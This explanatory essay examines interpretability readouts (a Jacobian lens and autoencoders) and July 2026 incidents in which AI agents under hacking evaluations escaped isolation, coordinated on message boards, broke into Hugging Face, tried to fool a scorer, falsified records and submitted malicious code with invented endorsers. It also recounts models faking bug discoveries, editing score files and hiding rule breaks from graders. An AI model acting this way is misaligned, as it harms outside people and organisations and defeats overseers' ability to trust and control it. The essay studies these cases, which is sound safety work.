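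Suppose we change the activation at layer ℓ and position t very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer activations at that position and every later one. A table of these effects, one number for each pair of input and output directions, is called a Jacobian. The effects vary with the text, so Gurnee and colleagues average them over positions and a thousand prompts:

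J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for all t′ ≥ t.

This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation h_ℓ, they multiply it by the matrix, rescale the result and apply the model's usual final step, W_U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

The readout consists of the highest-scoring tokens. The older logit lens omits J_ℓ, which amounts to assuming that every layer stores information in the same directions as the final layer.

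The logit lens can miss how later layers change an activation. In a toy example with two directions, the final step scores "real" by the first number in an activation and "fake" by the second, so the logit lens ranks "real" first for a middle-layer activation of (3, 1). If the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J_ℓ turns the activation into (1, 3), and the Jacobian lens ranks "fake" first.

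Because the matrix comes from the effects of small changes, the lens is closer to a causal method than an ordinary probe is. Interventions also support the lens. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the readout, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

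In the audit transcripts, the lens showed words that matched what the model was doing before this was clear from its text. In one case, after failing to find a bug, Opus 4.6 decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The readout included "panic" when the model changed its plan and "fake" as it wrote the word "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another case, it edited a file of scores instead of improving the system that produced them, and the readouts included "manipulation" while it typed the false values.

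The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the auditor has to realise they belong together. A plan whose main idea has no single-token name may not show up at all. The readout also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. An auditor can easily connect "spider", "legs" and "eight", but "fake" could refer to something the model is making, something it has noticed, or a subject in the text.

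In a case similar to the rigged calculator, Opus 4.6 silently replaced a tool's wrong value. The word "hiding" had appeared in the readout before the tool returned anything. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described tool calls as private. Although it might suggest a plan to deceive, such a plan would be odd before there was an error to conceal.

### Comparing the two readings

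Gurnee and colleagues also gave the lens to an automated auditor and scored the auditor on 18 claims about six transcripts. It did about as well as an auditor with the autoencoder on four transcripts and much worse on the other two. The reference answers came from the autoencoder study, so the comparison can show where the lens fails to reproduce the autoencoder's findings, but not which tool is right.

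The autoencoder and the lens disagreed in one case that can be checked against other evidence. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In a message that mentioned vodka, the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, while the lens showed nothing specifically Russian at that point. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's native language from slight cues.

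This evidence favours the autoencoder. In five transcripts, each with a different reply language, its descriptions mentioned the right language early and hardly ever a wrong one, so the activations must have carried some information about which language was coming. But the verbalizer was a copy of a Claude model and may have learned the same habit of guessing. The activations might have contained only the slight cues, and the verbalizer might have added the word "Russian".

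The two tools give fairly consistent results on evaluation awareness. Among about 94,000 positions in audit transcripts, the autoencoder flagged 198. A simple score from the lens, based on the words "fictional" and "simulation", ranked a flagged position above an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The score is useful for comparing groups of transcripts but poor for raising alarms, because a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the other positions would produce about 940 false alarms and at most 198 correct ones.

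Neel Nanda reviewed the lens at Anthropic's invitation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. His group reproduced the central results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He thinks the lens will help auditors think of explanations they might otherwise miss, but he expects many false positives and finds it less useful for confirming an explanation. He isn't fully convinced that autoencoders are a good way to detect evaluation awareness. He considers the agreement between the two tools some evidence for both, though they may agree partly because both depend on how the model represents words.

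### Whether the tools read knowledge or goals

Both methods show what an activation contains at one position, but not how the rest of the network will use that information. Whether a representation is part of a goal depends on that use.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to the model with the planted objective and found "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words, even when the prompt only asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the objective. They interpret this as a persistent representation of the hidden objective. The words could also persist because much of the model's training was about that subject, and Nanda warns that building such test models tends to have this effect. Winning the auditing game doesn't distinguish between these explanations either, because an agent only has to show what the target knows about its biases, not that the target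 is trying to please a reward model.

Another test model gives more direct evidence that a readout can reflect knowledge without the corresponding behaviour. The model was first trained on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning. After training on the documents alone, words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were common in the readout on ordinary coding requests. They became more common after reinforcement learning, so they partly reflect a disposition to cheat. But an auditor who saw them in a single model couldn't tell whether it had learned to cheat or had only been trained on descriptions of cheating.

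Readings can come closer to identifying an aim when they describe a specific action. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, received a training task that forbade macros. It used one anyway and added a variable to its code indicating that it had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions of its activations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. Together with the code, this is reasonable evidence of an aim within that task. It doesn't show whether the model was pursuing a high score for its own sake or would try to deceive anyone outside training.

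Developers can also change what the lens shows through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when interrupted during a task and asked for one. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" then became more common in the readout during uninterrupted tasks, and the model's average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the vectors for those words raised the score to 0.22, so in this case the vectors helped reduce dishonesty. A model with an ethical-looking readout could still behave dishonestly, especially if developers start rewarding models for the readout itself.

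A more promising way for auditors to identify a model's goals is to change what it represents about its situation and watch what it does, much as Mini and colleagues moved the cheese in their mazes. The edit from "reward" to "penalty" is a small example. The model's choice of numbers changed with which numbers it represented as bringing reward, as one would expect if it was pursuing the reward in that prompt.

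Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the blackmail scenario after removing the vectors for 28 tokens connected with tests and fiction, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the edit and in 13 of 180 after it.

Nanda points out that the edit may only have stopped the model from writing certain words, which could itself have changed what it did next. He still expects that some of the effect is real, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 of its 180 runs where it didn't mention a test. If leaving out the words were enough to produce blackmail at the edited model's rate, about four of those runs should have included an attempt.

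In the other 167 edited runs, Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail, and it usually reasoned that blackmail would be wrong whatever its situation. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that its good behaviour doesn't depend only on recognising the test. But Nanda expects such edits to remove only part of a concept, so the model may still have treated the scenario as staged, and it could behave worse in a real case.

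## What incidents with AI agents show about their goals

Unlike in the blackmail scenario, the AI agents in the July 2026 incidents targeted real companies and people. Developers and a government institute were testing the agents' hacking skills at the time. Investigators could read what the agents did and wrote, but they could not rerun the events with one condition changed, as they could in an experiment.

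### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve hidden data. The agents were supposed to work alone, cut off from the internet. Some of them found a way to leave each other messages and get online, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI attributes most of this activity to a research model it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards against hacking, also took part.

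OpenAI invited investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

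Most of the trouble started with tasks the agents could not do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks because OpenAI checked only the flag. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that an automated scorer would also read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the following days trying to fool this scorer.

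This false belief explains why the agents ignored a winning answer and attacked another company instead. An observer who knew how OpenAI scored the tasks but saw only the agents' actions would have been baffled. Arghal and colleagues had to estimate their grid agent's beliefs with an unreliable probe, whereas these agents wrote their belief down, and hundreds of them acted consistently with it over days of work.

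METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The investigators had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators didn't check these labels in detail, and they point out that an agent could want the records either to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online. METR's account fits the attack better, since many agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

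Agents often wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and then carried on. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it". But another agent called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. One kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Another asked the message board whether it could email a researcher to ask for data access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access). METR found that such hesitation rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

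### The other 112 runs

A few weeks later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar problem in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models, with open internet access, tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

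| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The uneventful runs show that these models don't attack outsiders every time they have a hard hacking task and an internet connection. Mythos 5 kept to the test in 34 of its 43 runs. If the runs were independent, its true rate of overstepping could be anywhere from about 10% to 35%. But they were not fully independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single sustained effort. The other five models had no cases in 44 runs, but if they all shared one rate, it could be as high as 7% and still produce that result about one time in twenty.

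A run without an unsanctioned action is evidence of restraint only if such an action would have helped and the agent noticed the opportunity. An agent that solved the challenge as intended had no reason to look further, and one that gave up early may never have thought of involving outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the agent believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI also saw agents overstep when they had everything they needed, so faulty prompts don't explain every case. Comparing how often Mythos 5 overstepped with faulty and with sound prompts would show more about its goals than the total of 10 in 122.

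### Three readings of the same behaviour

AISI explains the deception as a by-product of the agent trying to complete its assigned task. This explanation fits the case fairly well. Nobody had told the agents not to contact outsiders, and an agent that believed a software project was connected to the challenge could have seen attacking the project as a way to solve the challenge.

The explanation fits the Hugging Face case less well. Agents there were told to use a particular weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Those that concluded this was impossible tried to make it look as if they had done it. An agent determined to complete its task by any means might break rules to do so, but would not fake the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Faking success on tasks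 the agents could have completed properly would be even stronger evidence against the explanation, but the incident provides little evidence on that because so few of the tasks on the board were known to be solvable.

Alternatively, training may have given the models a drive towards high scores. OpenAI reviewed the training and found that it had rewarded this sort of conduct. One agent, asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original, got access to the original and copied it. Another had to set the time on a social media post. Its interface did not allow this, so it took control of the underlying machine and changed the time there. Both earned a positive reward, and this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

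However, the same history could have produced a habit of forcing a way past obstacles without any desire for the score. An agent with an impossible task never has to choose between the score and the task, so its behaviour doesn't show which one it is pursuing. If agents worked just as hard to get past the scorer after learning that nobody would score the run, that would count against a drive for scores.

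Some agents also took risks that a drive for their own score would not explain. They volunteered for experiments that could wreck their runs but would give the others information about the scorer. Many had little to lose, because they had already seen a calculated flag and believed that this disqualified them. One such agent, which still had a very large budget for further work, hesitated but then agreed, reasoning that "Our own utility maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed one of these experiments removed its own version just before submitting because it decided the risk to its task was too high. An OpenAI researcher told METR that the models had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain some of the generosity.

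The agents may also have had no stable goal and have been mostly imitating each other or confused. Many could not say how the attack would help them. The label "opportunistic exploration" applied to 44 of the 100 agents in METR's sample, and newcomers often joined whichever project was under way without much deliberation. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it. In AISI's most serious case, the agent appeared to have mistaken an unrelated software project for part of its challenge, according to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026).

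OpenAI also reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 with ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software. This favours the same reading, because a goal that belonged to the model should depend less on the prompt, though the different software may also have removed opportunities. Trhlik and colleagues' finding that models' preferences shift with the kind of text they are writing also supports this reading.

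However, the agents kept pursuing the same outcome when something blocked them. OpenAI erased their earlier message board on 6 July, and two days later agents had built new ones by a different method. Their largest projects were attempts to replace the program they had to attack, alter their own records and interfere with the scoring, all of which were ways to get a pass. An agent acting alone did this too. In May, before there was any message board, it tried to break through its network restrictions during training because it could not open the files for a spreadsheet task.

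The 700 agents amount to far fewer than 700 independent observations, because about 95% of them were copies of one model and the agents were reading the same messages. The research model had also trained while the earlier boards existed, so it may have built a new one out of learned habit. Confusion and imitation would be much harder to defend as explanations if fresh agents, with no board and unrelated prompts, kept reaching the same outcome by different routes.

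The evidence probably best fits a combination of training and circumstances. Training seems to have strengthened a general tendency to get a pass by any available route, and the impossible tasks and the messages from other agents then determined how far that tendency went. This is goal-directed in the behavioural sense, at least within a run, but neither incident shows whether anything inside the model represents a high score as a goal.

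### What the agents' written reasoning adds

For many of the agents, the transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) suggestion that the models might not have considered their work cheating. Fortune published this in late July, before METR had released the transcripts' contents. An agent that writes "The user only authorizes target server" can report that limit, and a failure to think of it can't explain the agent's later actions. An agent's reasoning can also reveal its intent more directly than its actions do. In the AISI case, the agent used a second account to endorse its malicious code. According to a summary of its reasoning reproduced by Willison, it delayed the endorsement by a few minutes to make it look independent.

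Such sentences still don't show what caused the action. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, an essay by someone who trains very small networks to add, points out that either outcome would have been easy to explain afterwards. When an agent notes that an attack is unauthorised and continues, people say that it wanted too badly to succeed, but if it had stopped, they would have said that it understood and respected the limit. The essay proposes looking for an internal representation of the limit, checking whether its strength predicts which agents stop, and then changing it to see whether behaviour changes. OpenAI has deactivated the research model and barred its own researchers from using it, so the test will need a different model.

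A model's written reasoning can also omit a motive, as Claude Opus 4.6's did with the reward for even numbers. A model may recognise a test without saying so, too. This matters in the AISI case because AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its targets were real. A model that lies to people it thinks are characters in an exercise has a different motive from one that knowingly deceives real people.

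The ExploitGym agents seem to have been candid in their reasoning. At least 96 of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents had falsified, all of them apparently small tests, but METR found no evidence that agents shaped their reasoning to fool the scorer. The investigators suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on what models write in their reasoning. If so, the candour could disappear if that policy changed. The search also could not have detected a motive that an agent kept out of its reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its later model GPT-6 Astra, so the reasoning may be less informative in future incidents.

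Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of this reasoning. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described a disguised malicious code change without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but could not rule it out. The finding that agents often recognised the attack as out of scope came from scans of only 10 to 30 transcripts, which is too few to estimate a reliable percentage.

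### Which agents to count

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. It was 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, and over 90% of those already established there when the attack began. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in total but withheld the exact number. If the total was 20,000, to take an illustrative figure, 3.5% took part. Most of the agents launched never found the board, so the low percentage isn't evidence of restraint. The agents in the over-90% group had already spent hours among others working on ways to cheat, so their behavior is weak evidence of what a typical agent would do.

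Incidents also come to light because something goes wrong. OpenAI's staff had already found agents using an improvised message board after an alert on 27 June, and decided that the evaluation could continue. If the agents had never broken into another company, outsiders might never have heard about the boards. The public record therefore probably leaves out similar behaviour that does no visible damage, and cases where an agent considers an attack and decides against it.

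The test conditions were also unusual. Both organisations had switched off safeguards and asked the models to hack something, so attacking a third party was less of a departure from the task than it would be for an agent booking flights. Impossible tasks are less unusual. OpenAI says that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to make sure every problem can be solved as intended, and the agent that tried to get past its network restrictions in May had only been asked to fill in a spreadsheet.
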